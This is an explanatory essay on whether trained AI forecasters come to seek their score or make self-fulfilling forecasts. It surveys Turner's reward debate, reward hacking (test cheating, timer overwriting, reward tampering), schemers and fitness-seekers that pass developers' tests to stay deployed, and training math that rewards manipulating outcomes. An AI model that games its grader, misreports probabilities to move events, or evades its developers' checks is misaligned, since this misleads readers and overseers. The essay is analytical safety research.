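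People are the best evidence against Turner's view, as he acknowledges. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He therefore expects generally intelligent systems to care about reward to some extent, but as a secondary motive. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a commenter who has studied dopamine argues that people do pursue reward, but do it badly because they judge the future by imagining a few vivid outcomes, and that a more capable reasoner would pursue it more strictly. That argument applies to agents that choose actions by predicting their future rewards, but a forecaster can estimate the chance that a bank fails without predicting its own reward.

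### What would strengthen a self-fulfilling report

Suppose a model makes four attempts at forecasting whether a certain bank would fail within the year. The question has already resolved, and the bank did fail. In one attempt, the model reasons that reporting a high probability would frighten depositors and so cause the bank to fail, although no depositor will ever see the report.

| Reasoning in the attempt | Report | Brier loss | Multiplier |
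|---|---|---|---|
| Few banks fail in any one year | 0.02 | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| The balance sheet shows large losses | 0.60 | 0.16 | +0.33 |
| The regulator called the bank sound | 0.10 | 0.81 | −0.32 |
| A high report would cause a run and so come true | 0.90 | 0.01 | +0.48 |

Luck alone makes training reinforce the idea of a self-fulfilling report most strongly, and the idea would lose this advantage over many questions. If 30 of 100 similar banks failed, a model that reported a 0.9 chance of failure for every bank would have an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.21 if it reported 0.3 for every bank.

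Training will reinforce the idea of making forecasts self-fulfilling in the long run only if the idea sometimes occurs to the model, it changes the report, and the changed reports score better on average. Training on resolved questions cannot meet the last condition, because the outcomes do not respond to the reports. Turtel and colleagues remove all information dated after the forecast from the model's inputs, and a separate, fixed process determines the outcome. A model that adjusts its forecasts for readers who do not exist will therefore tend to score worse. A model that recognizes it is answering an old question can understand self-fulfilling forecasts and still report its best estimate, so this training will neither remove that knowledge nor teach the model to use it.

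Thoughts about the score itself are different, because if the grader makes no mistakes, "Which report will score best?" and "How likely is this?" have the same answer on resolved questions. How much training strengthens each line of thought then depends on how often it already appears in the model's reasoning.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a network chooses among several lines of reasoning and has one adjustable number for each. The higher the number, the more often it uses that line. If line i has probability π_i and average reward r_i, and the average reward over all lines is r̄, the policy gradient changes its number in proportion to

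π_i (r_i − r̄).

Suppose that in half its attempts the model estimates how likely the event is, and in 1% it works out which report will score best. Both methods lead to the same reports, so both beat the average score by the same amount, but training reinforces the first fifty times as much because it is used fifty times as often, and its lead grows. Even if the second method beat the average by ten times as much, the first would still get five times the reinforcement. The numbers would differ in real networks, where lines of reasoning share parameters.

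Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates, among other effects, the same rich-get-richer pattern, in which the strategies a model tries early in training can determine which solution it ends up with.

However, a rare line of reasoning can catch up if it helps on many tasks. Turner himself noted in 2022 that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, while strengthening each specialized skill on only a few. *Physics of RL* (2026) finds, in a mathematical toy model, that reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rare still comes to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be, and a plot of required diversity against initial rarity is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The model is deliberately simple and does not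 show how diverse a real training programme would have to be.

Training only on forecasts probably lacks this kind of diversity. Questions about elections, tariffs and bank failures require different facts, but a model can answer all of them by estimating probabilities, so thinking about the score doesn't help on a wider range of questions. A general-purpose language model trained on coding, mathematics and conversation before forecasting is more likely to learn to think about the score. No single skill earns reward on all those tasks, but working out what the grader rewards might help with most of them.

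Even a network that learns to search may not keep searching. In the 2024 discussion, Gwern argues that planning takes more computation than habit, so it is often worth turning the results of planning into a simple rule. For example, once a network has learned to follow a reward that switches between two levers, a one-line program that checks its recent rewards could replace it and use a tiny fraction of the computation. A forecaster could likewise work out how to answer a type of question and later do so from habit. Gwern's larger point is that there is no firm boundary between systems that search and systems that rely on habit.

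### What a predictor knows about itself

To choose reports for their effect on depositors, a forecaster must also connect its current answer with the number depositors will read. In 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published a story about an imaginary prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, and the danger that it would make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that an ordinary predictor would not do this by default.

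Maxwell argues that a learning algorithm does not automatically know anything about itself. People have brains but must study neuroscience to find out how brains work. Similarly, a predictor trained on data about itself would look for patterns in that data as it would in any other. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but nothing in the model would identify that machine as the predictor itself. Maxwell calls such a predictor a dualist because, like a philosopher who separates mind from body, it treats itself as separate from the world it models.

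If the Predict-O-Matic's model included its own next answer as a factor in a forecast, and it tried to simulate that answer in detail, the simulated machine would have to simulate another, and so on without end. A practical system would need to stop this regress, perhaps by switching to a cruder model of itself, such as a summary of its track record.

Maxwell also points out that a predictor cannot use its answer as an input before it has produced one. He compares it with a stock analyst who believes a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, he realizes that readers would sell and make the forecast false, so he looks for a column that will still be true once people have read it (a fixed point). This takes an extra step after the original forecast, and Maxwell sees no reason why a system trained to make the forecast would add it.

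Evan Hubinger, lead author of the learned-optimization paper discussed earlier, disagreed in the comments, arguing that machine learning favours simple models. A predictor with a detailed model of itself would store its prediction method twice, once to make predictions and once in its model of itself. A simpler network would use one copy for both, and so would identify the predictor it models as itself. Maxwell replied that the file-compression program zip has no special advantage in compressing its own source code, and the two did not reach agreement.

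Hubinger's argument applies only if the training data give the predictor a reason to model itself. Maxwell assumed that they usually would not, but that assumption is weaker now than in 2019. Current language models are trained on a lot of text about language models, including their use in forecasting, and developers can tell a model in the prompt what it is and who will read its answers. The model can then use the same general knowledge as a human analyst to infer that depositors will see its report, without simulating itself in detail.

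Maxwell had in mind a model that learns from a fixed set of situations and outcomes. Lukas Finnveden asked what would happen if the model made predictions about the real future and learned from the results. He expected this training to favour models that found self-fulfilling predictions, and Maxwell agreed that it would be closer to reinforcement learning than to the design he was defending. Finnveden's expectation needs correcting, because a self-fulfilling prediction can score badly. In the original bank example, the only report that is true once announced has the worst expected Brier loss.

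Predictions can also become self-fulfilling when training doesn't reward this and the machine does no search. Demski gave the example of someone who keeps asking the machine what they will do and often follows its answers. The machine learns from their behaviour, the behaviour becomes more regular, and the predictions become more accurate. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell accepted that repeated use could have this effect. Each new forecast accounts for how people reacted to the last one, and the series may settle on a number that remains accurate after it is announced.

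In the bank example, suppose the forecaster first reports a 0.9 chance of failure. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the actual chance becomes 0.82. When someone asks again, the forecaster sees how depositors reacted and reports 0.82, which lowers the chance to about 0.76. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the fixed point at 0.5, and after ten rounds the report is about 0.54. The forecaster is only correcting its estimate. A score maximizer would not follow this path, because the expected Brier loss rises from 0.154 at the first report towards 0.25.

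Repeated sincere corrections can still do harm. In the bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are true. If the response curve rises throughout, corrections that start below 0.6 move towards 0.1, and those that start above 0.6 move towards 0.9. A forecaster that began at 0.65 could make a bank run very likely just by sincerely correcting its forecast. A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster was seeking a good score.

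Maxwell's follow-up also describes how merely believing that accurate predictors exist could lead a machine to a fixed point. Suppose the machine writes a story about the future in which an important person consults a predictor that is always right. In the first draft, the predictor's announcement causes something other than what it predicted. This contradicts the predictor's perfect record, so the machine revises the announcement to match the event. The new announcement changes the person's decision, which changes the event again. The machine keeps revising until the announcement and the event agree. This could happen even if the machine didn't identify the predictor as itself, or if the story were about another company's forecaster. In the comments, Maxwell conceded that it would not necessarily happen, because correcting one part of the story might make another part less plausible.

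These arguments are about an imaginary machine. Demski noted that Maxwell's version, which models the world coarsely and examines important parts in more detail, is very different from most modern machine learning. But a language model that reasons in words before answering could revise a story in roughly this way, so the defence that a forecaster lacks self-knowledge is weaker for today's forecasters than it was for the Predict-O-Matic. The argument about what training strengthens still holds, because a forecaster can know about its influence without having learned to choose reports by their score.

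### Turner's revision

By 2025 language models were often cheating on their tasks, for example by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Many people took this as evidence against Turner's 2022 essay. He responded in December 2025 with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, which argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to do well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner says his 2022 essay was only about reward optimization and that almost all the observed cheating is specification gaming. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which models very rarely tampered with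 their reward function.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, interprets the same evidence differently. He cites test-cheating by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example of reward-seeking behaviour, but considers this compatible with the essay's main point, that reward maximization does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

For a forecaster, tampering would mean something like changing the stored scores or editing the page the grader reads. But a forecaster can seek a good score without doing either, by choosing the report it expects to score best. Turner counts choices made for that reason as reward optimization too, and says there are no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. Different motives can produce the same behaviour, and even a model's written reasoning may not show which motive produced it. A model that writes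 "to get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward, want it as a means to something else, be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text.

Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in reinforcement learning, and that the system would not yet have a concept of reward at that stage. People, for example, value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner says he had not understood this in 2022, when he was mostly thinking about robots.

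This is one of three reasons he now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than he did then. Another is that models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and may do the same once they see themselves as clever AI systems. He also thinks models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one through instructions or targeted training. This does not show that ordinary training would produce one, but it matters for a forecaster prompted to maximize its Brier score, since its developers would be asking for that motive directly.

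Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a credible result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning can either complete the task or get more reward, but not both. The system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across a variety of tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, with no instruction to maximize reward and no training on examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it, so finding an unintended solution would not count.

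Turner's second prediction is about the cause of such a result. It would fail only if the first failed and researchers also showed that the behaviour did not depend on what the model had read about AI. They could show this by reproducing the behaviour in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI, by finding that it persists after a reliable method has removed stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or by tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

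These conditions would miss some score-seeking forecasters. If the news site is about to list a solvent bank as failed, a forecaster might report 0.98 because it expects the grader to use the listing, and it might favor the score whenever truth and score differ. Such a forecaster would easily pass 70% and meet the definition in Turner's 2022 essay, but it would not have changed the listing or deceived anyone who assigns scores. Both of Turner's predictions could therefore be correct even if trained forecasters routinely preferred a good score to a true report.

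Several replies to the 2025 essay question how clear his distinction is. One commenter mentions a model that was told to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another commenter treats the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at the world, although overwriting it looks like tampering with the reward. In forecasting, the news site is the same kind of input. Another reply describes OpenAI's model o3 as wanting to "solve the task", where solving the task means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, though its writer doubts that o3 would take direct control of its reward if it could.

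Another commenter asks why the distinction matters once a model is in use, when there will presumably be no reward signal to overwrite. Forecasters are unusual because anyone can keep scoring their published forecasts after training ends. A forecaster that had learned to care about its score would still have one to pursue, while one that had learned only to estimate probabilities would have no reason to treat the published scores differently from any other fact about the world.

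## The view that training favours several motives that score equally well

Turner and his critics disagree about which kind of system training produces. According to a third position, training often leaves that open, because several motives lead to the same answers and so earn the same scores. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out this position in December 2025 as the behavioural selection model. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues call their account the clearest existing discussion of how AI systems generalize at the level of behaviour in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026).

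### Motives that earn the same score

The model treats a network as a collection of patterns of thought that compete to control its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when training rewards the behaviour it causes. The model therefore predicts that the patterns driving a system after training will be those whose effects on behaviour during training contributed most to their being selected.

Mallen and Shlegeris answer with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The forecaster's version is mostly a single chain:

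pattern of thought → report → outcome → recorded resolution → score → influence after training

The recorded resolution is the outcome the grader treats as true. A second arrow runs directly from the report to the score, because the score depends on how well the report matches the record. The arrow from report to outcome exists only if readers can act on the report before the event is settled. If the question is already resolved, that arrow disappears, and the report can affect the score only through the direct arrow.

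Fitness-seekers want influence after training, or something just before it in this chain, such as the score. Schemers seek that influence as a means to something further along, such as money or power years later. The third family consists of kludges, which are collections of narrower drives that training has tuned to earn top scores together. A forecaster like this might start from base rates, copy betting odds and lean towards whatever one news site tends to report, with no goal connecting these habits.

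All three can fit the same training perfectly, because on resolved questions that were graded correctly they give the same reports as a forecaster that cares only about the truth. They can differ on the two earlier cases: the news site that will wrongly list a solvent bank as failed, and the live bank question with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

| What the forecaster aims at | Report when the site will be wrong | Report on the live bank question |
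|---|---|---|
| A true forecast of the event | Near 0 | 0.5 |
| A true forecast of the record | Near 1 | 0.5 |
| A good score | Near 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Staying in use after training | Near 1, unless its developers would notice and retrain it | Whichever report its developers and clients will accept |
| A long-term goal, such as a rival bank's profits | The same, for as long as it needs to stay in use | 1, if it can get away with causing a failure |
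| Nothing in particular (a kludge) | Near 1 if its habits cover this site | Whatever its habits produce |

The forecaster that aims at the truth about the event loses a little score whenever a record is wrong, so strictly speaking it is not among the fittest. It survives if such errors are too rare to affect selection much. Developers can also reduce its disadvantage by asking what the site will list, since an honest forecaster could then answer near 1. This is similar to inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that the model can use it without becoming the kind of system that cheats.

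The motives are worth distinguishing because of the differences in the table. A forecaster that wants a good score can look for new ways to get one whenever its situation changes, and might discover that extreme reports about banks come true. A kludge that has learned one site's mistakes is unlikely to do this, even if the two had identical scores throughout training. Seeing a model exploit its grader is therefore not enough to tell how it will behave once people start reading its forecasts.

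### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find several related motives about as plausible. Each is a single goal that applies to every task, and none needs any reasoning that training does not use. Schemers also have one goal for every task, but they must also reason that a good score is worth having only while it serves their long-term plan. Since training never uses the condition about the plan, that condition may disappear and leave a system that simply wants to be selected. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

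The familiar kind of reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If each forecast has its own Brier loss, an episode is one question and any searching the forecaster does for it. A forecaster with this motive has no reason to make one forecast worse in order to score better on later ones.

A narrower motive concerns only the current action. Reinforcement learning strengthens an action taken at step t according to its return,

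G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at that step and γ discounts later rewards. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end, so every action in the episode has the same return and a system that seeks return behaves just like one that seeks reward. The two can separate if the training rule gives different actions slightly different incentives, for example by limiting how much each action's probability can change in one update.

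The third type wants to be the system that developers deploy after training, even at the cost of reward. Redwood Research calls it a deployment influence seeker and considers it harder to detect. In the "honest tests" that Redwood proposes, developers offer a system real control over its own reward inside an isolated computer. A reward-seeker should accept even if it knows that the developers will then remove it. A forecasting version could be simpler. Developers tell the forecaster, truthfully, that the grader will mark a solvent bank as failed and that they will discard any version that reports a probability of failure near 1. A score-seeker reports near 1 anyway because it doesn't care what happens after this question. An influence-seeker reports near 0, so the test can't distinguish it from an honest forecaster.

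The test works only if the system believes what its developers tell it. Training against bad results may teach the system to stop believing them. Discarding every version that fails also favours versions that have learned to pass, whether because they are honest or because they want to stay in use. Redwood Research expects competitive pressure to lead some companies to make this mistake.

After training, some fitness-seekers might always act as though they might still be in training, however strong the evidence against it. Others would switch to different motives as they became confident that nobody was about to modify them. For a forecaster trained only on resolved questions, the first kind could be safer. It would treat a live question about a bank as a past one whose outcome no report could change, so it would see nothing to gain from announcing 0 or 1. Its forecast might still be wrong,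 because it would ignore how publishing the forecast affects the outcome.

### How varied training could tip the balance

If several motives fit the training equally well in the end, which one a network acquires may depend on which it learns fastest. The toy model in *Physics of RL* describes that race. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't:

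expected reward = P × R + (1 − P) × L.

P is the probability that the model reasons about reward in an attempt, R is the average reward when it does, and L is the average reward when it doesn't. *Physics of RL* calls L the local skill because a habit that works in one training environment may be useless in the next. Attempts of either kind can eventually reach a perfect score, so reasoning about reward has no permanent advantage.

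All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The model writes each as a logistic function of an adjustable parameter, for example P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training changes the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. With equal learning rates, the updates in a single environment are

- for P: P(1 − P)(R − L)
- for R: P × R(1 − R)
- for L: (1 − P) × L(1 − L).

The first expression shows that reasoning about reward becomes more common only while it earns more than the alternative. The other two show that each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and these earn an average of 0.6 while the rest average 0.4.

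| Quantity | Starting value | First update to its parameter |
|---|---|---|
| P, how often the model reasons about reward | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002 |
| R, skill when it does | 0.6 | 0.01 × 0.24 ≈ 0.002 |
| L, local skill | 0.4 | 0.99 × 0.24 ≈ 0.238 |

The update to local skill is about 120 times as large as the update to P. If we run the equations forward, local skill reaches 0.6 while P is still barely above 1%. By then, reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage, and it becomes rarer as local skill keeps improving.

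Transfer between environments can change this result. Suppose the model trains in many environments at once, and that learning to reason about reward in one makes it equally likely to do so in all the others, while local skill does not transfer at all. The updates to P then add up across environments, and with about 120 environments, P rises as fast as local skill at the first step. Whether reward-seeking eventually wins depends on whether the skill of reasoning about reward also transfers. If it transfers fully, P passes one half before local skill reaches 0.7. If only the habit transfers, and the model must learn to use it well in each environment separately, P peaks below 2% and then falls.

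This race explains the earlier scaling result: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be before it dominates. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that vary in difficulty and in how much they share. The result holds only if reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. Even without an initial advantage, reward-seeking can win if a model gets better at it quickly enough. The post recommends testing its model's assumptions in small language models, where researchers could measure transfer and set the starting skills, before anyone applies it to a large training run.

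Training on forecasts alone meets these conditions poorly, because every question uses the skill of estimating probabilities. If that skill transfers across questions as well as reasoning about reward does, its updates add up too, and the ratio stays at 120 to 1 no matter how many questions the developers add.

The example also assumed an advantage of 0.2 for reasoning about reward. On correctly graded resolved questions the advantage is zero, and so is the update to P. Occasional grading errors would raise the advantage only slightly. If it were 0.001, as in the earlier case of one predictable error per thousand questions, and the other figures stayed the same, the update to local skill would be about 24,000 times the update to P. A beginner might gain more from reasoning about reward, since thinking about the Brier loss could teach it to avoid reports of 0 and 1 sooner, but this gain would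 shrink as its ordinary forecasting improved.

A general-purpose model that had learned to think about its grader while training on coding and mathematics could begin forecasting training with P at 0.5 instead of 0.01. Training on correctly graded resolved questions would not then reduce P, because neither motive would have an advantage over the other.

Commenters on *Physics of RL* questioned whether transfer favours reward-seeking in particular. One pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalizes very well too. Diverse training could just as easily strengthen arithmetic, careful reading or the habit of checking one's work. Expecting a reward-seeker requires believing that reasoning about reward still helps a model that already has these skills. It might help where graders make systematic mistakes, but much less where they reward correct answers.

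The same commenter wanted the model to include the resources needed to learn and use each skill. Including them would favour reward-seeking if one general skill could replace hundreds of local ones. But if reasoning about reward relied on the local skill in every environment, it would take extra resources that would be better spent improving the local skill. Forecasting looks more like the second case, because a forecaster must estimate how likely an event is before it can work out which report will score best. According to a footnote to the post, however, reward-seeking would win more easily than in the basic model if improvements in local skill also improved the results of reasoning about reward, but not the reverse. Dependence on local skill therefore helps reward-seeking if the extra reasoning uses no resources, but hurts it if the reasoning uses many.

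### Whether starting points matter more than selection

When two motives earn exactly the same reward, training still increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start, as in the earlier example of two forecasting methods. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for a model that chooses among fixed policies, or ways of responding, in varying proportions. Under idealized training, the share of policies with lower average reward shrinks toward zero, and among those tied for the highest reward, the ratio of the more common to the less common keeps rising.

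Geodesic, a research group that studies what models are like before reinforcement learning, applies the same mathematics to motives. In its simulation, an aligned and a misaligned motive succeed equally often during training, but the misaligned one fails on other tasks. Three runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical learning curves, but only the run that starts with more of the aligned motive generalizes well. Runs that start with equal amounts of two behaviours that score equally well can also end with different ones by chance, because real training bases each update on a limited number of attempts.

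Experiments with small language models illustrate how training can change the mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues first taught a one-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered science questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite, although the questions were the same. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on A questions alone. It became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero because Alice refused those questions, though the model could still have answered them.

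Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting because it used dates. The model began as a mixture of three characters, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused any later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 character dominant. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A forecaster is always in a similar position, because it is trained on resolved questions and used on open ones. Good results on each new batch of resolved questions would not reveal a motive that leads it to answer open questions differently. However, the researchers had built the refusals into every character, so the experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how often it arises naturally.

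A language model's dispositions before forecast training may therefore matter more than the small differences in reward between motives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a forecaster may begin as something like a conscientious analyst and give honest estimates because such a person would. But the training text also contains gamblers, pundits and clever machines that do anything for a higher score, so the initial mix of characters need not favour honesty.

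*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should deliberately influence which of these motives a model learns. Reward constrains motives even less than it constrains actions, so developers could change why a model gives its answers without reducing its score. They might use prompts that present forecasting as an effort to inform readers, or discard attempts whose reasoning treats the question as a scoring game. The post acknowledges that such training might change only what a model says about its motives. It also takes seriously the objection that motives are just a human interpretation of patterns in behaviour, but argues that the evidence so far suggests they are real and affect how models generalize.

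The starting mixture has less influence when motives earn different rewards. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest method solves 80% of tasks and a cheating method always gets full reward. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns the honest method, but with enough further training it switches to cheating, which earns the remaining 20% of reward. A forecaster whose grader makes predictable mistakes could follow the same course, though it would take far longer with a much smaller difference in reward. OpenAI found that large language models became more sensitive to the grader's preferences over the course of reinforcement learning, so the starting mixture evidently does not fully determine which motives a model ends up with.

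Selection and starting points may not fully explain an AI's motives. One of the behavioural selection model's two originators has since said that it leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of AI motives. People's aims owe a great deal to culture as well as to what natural selection favoured in their ancestors. AI systems that keep memories, exchange messages or influence their own training could likewise change their aims after release. A forecaster that answers each question afresh has little opportunity to change in this way. One that kept notes on its past forecasts and regularly read how it ranked against its rivals could come to treat the ranking as the purpose of its work, even if nothing in its original training had favoured that motive.

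## Which training procedures reward influence over the outcome

Training can teach a forecaster to use its influence on events only if reports that use it earn better scores. Whether this happens depends on both the scoring rule and whether the training update takes into account that a different report would have led to a different outcome. Two developers could train the same network with the same Brier loss on the same live questions about banks, but compute the update differently. One could get a forecaster that tells depositors the truth, and the other could get one that announces that a bank is certain to fail.

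### Two gradients from one loss

Gradient descent changes a number in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a developer uses it to adjust the report p in the original bank example, where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

In stop-gradient training, the developer publishes p, waits to see whether the bank fails, and records the outcome y as 1 or 0. The developer then differentiates (p − y)² as if y were a fixed number, so no gradient passes through the outcome. This gives 2(p − y), or 2(p − f(p)) on average, where f(p) is the probability of failure after p is published. Each step therefore moves the report towards f(p), in proportion to the gap between them. At 0.6 the bank fails 58% of the time, so the report falls, while at 0.4 it fails 42% of the time, so the report rises. The report settles at 0.5, which matches the actual probability of failure but has the worst expected score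 of any report.

The other method differentiates the whole expected loss, 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², including the part that comes from depositors' reactions. The gradient is 0.6 − 1.2p, which is −0.12 at p = 0.6, so gradient descent raises the report. Any report that starts above 0.5 moves to 1, and any that starts below 0.5 moves to 0. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at 0.6, the report reaches 1 in 15 steps under the full gradient, while under stop-gradient training it has by then moved to about 0.55.

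The two gradients differ by one term:

0.6 − 1.2p = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term on the right rewards accuracy. The second rewards influence, and is the product of f′(p) and 1 − 2p. The factor f′(p), which is 0.8 here, is how strongly the event's probability responds to the report, and 1 − 2p is how much the loss changes as the event becomes more likely. At 0.6 the accuracy term is 0.04 and the influence term is −0.16, so the influence term outweighs the accuracy term. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same split for proper scoring rules in general.

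In a companion post, Treutlein and Hudson prove when stop-gradient training settles on a true report. The scoring rule must be strictly proper and must penalize small errors near the fixed point. The response function must be smooth there, with a slope below 1. Training must start close enough to the fixed point and take small steps. In the bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the slope is 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1 and 0.64 at the fixed point 0.9, so training can settle at either. It moves away from the third fixed point, 0.6, where the slope is 1.225. The starting point determines whether training reaches 0.1 or 0.9, regardless of which scores better.

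The theorem allows steep negative slopes, which arise when raising the forecast makes the predicted event much less likely. For example, a higher forecast that a bank will fail might make a government rescue much more likely. A forecaster that jumped straight to the last observed failure rate could then swing between high and low forecasts forever, while one that moved in small steps would still converge. But if the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast exceeds 50% and lets it fail otherwise, no forecast is accurate once announced, so training has nothing to converge on.

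### How false the best-scoring report can be

The split also explains why the best-scoring report is rarely true. At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero. For the Brier loss and a report between 0 and 1, this happens only if the report is exactly 0.5 or small changes in the report do not affect the event's probability. The bank example meets this condition because its fixed point is 0.5, but the true report still scores worse than any other.

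Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response function has that probability as its only fixed point, yet a false report scores better. This can happen even when the function's slope is below 1 throughout, so that a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability.

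They also limit how false a score-optimal report can be. Under the Brier loss, setting the two terms to cancel gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

so the error is at most half the slope. Suppose f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p, a fairly weak response. The true report is 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.210. The score-optimal report is 0.2, after which the event has a probability of 0.275 and the expected loss is 0.205. The forecaster misleads its readers by 7.5 percentage points to gain 0.005.

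A report can have a small error and still be far from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a response function that starts at 0.024, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and then stays flat. Its only fixed point is 0.8, where the expected Brier loss is 0.16. A report of 0 is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points and has an expected loss of 0.024. An auditor comparing such forecasts with events would find the forecaster almost perfectly accurate, even though its report made the event unlikely and the only exactly correct forecast, 0.8, would have made it likely.

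Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical size of such errors by generating 1,000 random linear responses for questions with five possible outcomes. They found the Brier-optimal report for 948 of them; the other calculations ran too long. The straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, which combines the errors in all five, averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. Errors above 5 to 10% were common, but the random responses were often strong, and nobody knows how strongly real events respond to forecasts.

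For questions with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the reported probability, at a rate K, so the error of the best report is at most the slope divided by K. In the original bank example, K = 80 moves the best report from 0 or 1 to 0.55, at which the bank fails 54% of the time. But a misreport of a given size is then penalized about 600,000 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half, so training on this rule would put almost no pressure on a network to get the middling probabilities right.

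Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. That remedy is unavailable with three or more outcomes, such as failure, survival and takeover. For weak responses, the error a designer must tolerate is then at least proportional to the slope. When several reports are true, the two-outcome rule still gives one of them a higher score. In the bank run example, this would be the report near 0.9, although the designer could reverse the rule to reward the one near 0.1 more.

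*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reached a more hopeful result in a narrower model that includes audits. Proper scoring rules could reward manipulation there too, but a simple class of other rules removed the incentive. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) places no restriction on how the forecast affects the event. It proves that ordinary scoring rules cannot ensure true forecasts in general, and proposes a score that estimates the gap between the forecast and the probability that the forecast produced, leaving out how predictable the event was.

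Suppose two similar banks receive the same published report p and fail independently, each with probability f(p). If their outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has expected value (p − f(p))², which is only the accuracy part of the Brier loss. The best report is then 0.5, even under the full gradient. A single bank can't supply both outcomes because it fails only once, and it is hard to find two events that respond to the same report in the same way.

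Boeken and colleagues also consider conditional forecasts, such as the probability that a bank fails if depositors withdraw their money and the probability that it fails if they do not. If the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, no report can change either probability. An ordinary scoring rule can still reward a forecaster for misstating one of them, as in the earlier example of the adviser and the client.

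### Reinforcement learning and the order of events

The policy-gradient methods used for language models never differentiate the loss with respect to the report. They make better-scoring reports more likely, so a report gets credit for everything that followed from it, including the outcome. If the model gives report p with probability π(p), and L(p) is the expected loss once readers have reacted, training changes π to reduce

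Σ π(p) L(p).

L(p) includes the response function. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy gradients therefore push towards the score-optimal report, as does Q-learning, which estimates a score for each possible report and picks the report with the highest estimate.

Suppose a forecaster covers many banks like the one in the example, publishing 0.6 for some and 0.7 for others. The reports of 0.6 are wrong by 0.02 and have an average loss of 0.244. The reports of 0.7 are wrong by 0.04 but have a lower average loss, 0.226. Training therefore makes 0.7 more common, then 0.8, and eventually 1. The forecaster only has to try different reports and be scored on what happens afterwards, so this can happen even if it doesn't know that depositors exist.

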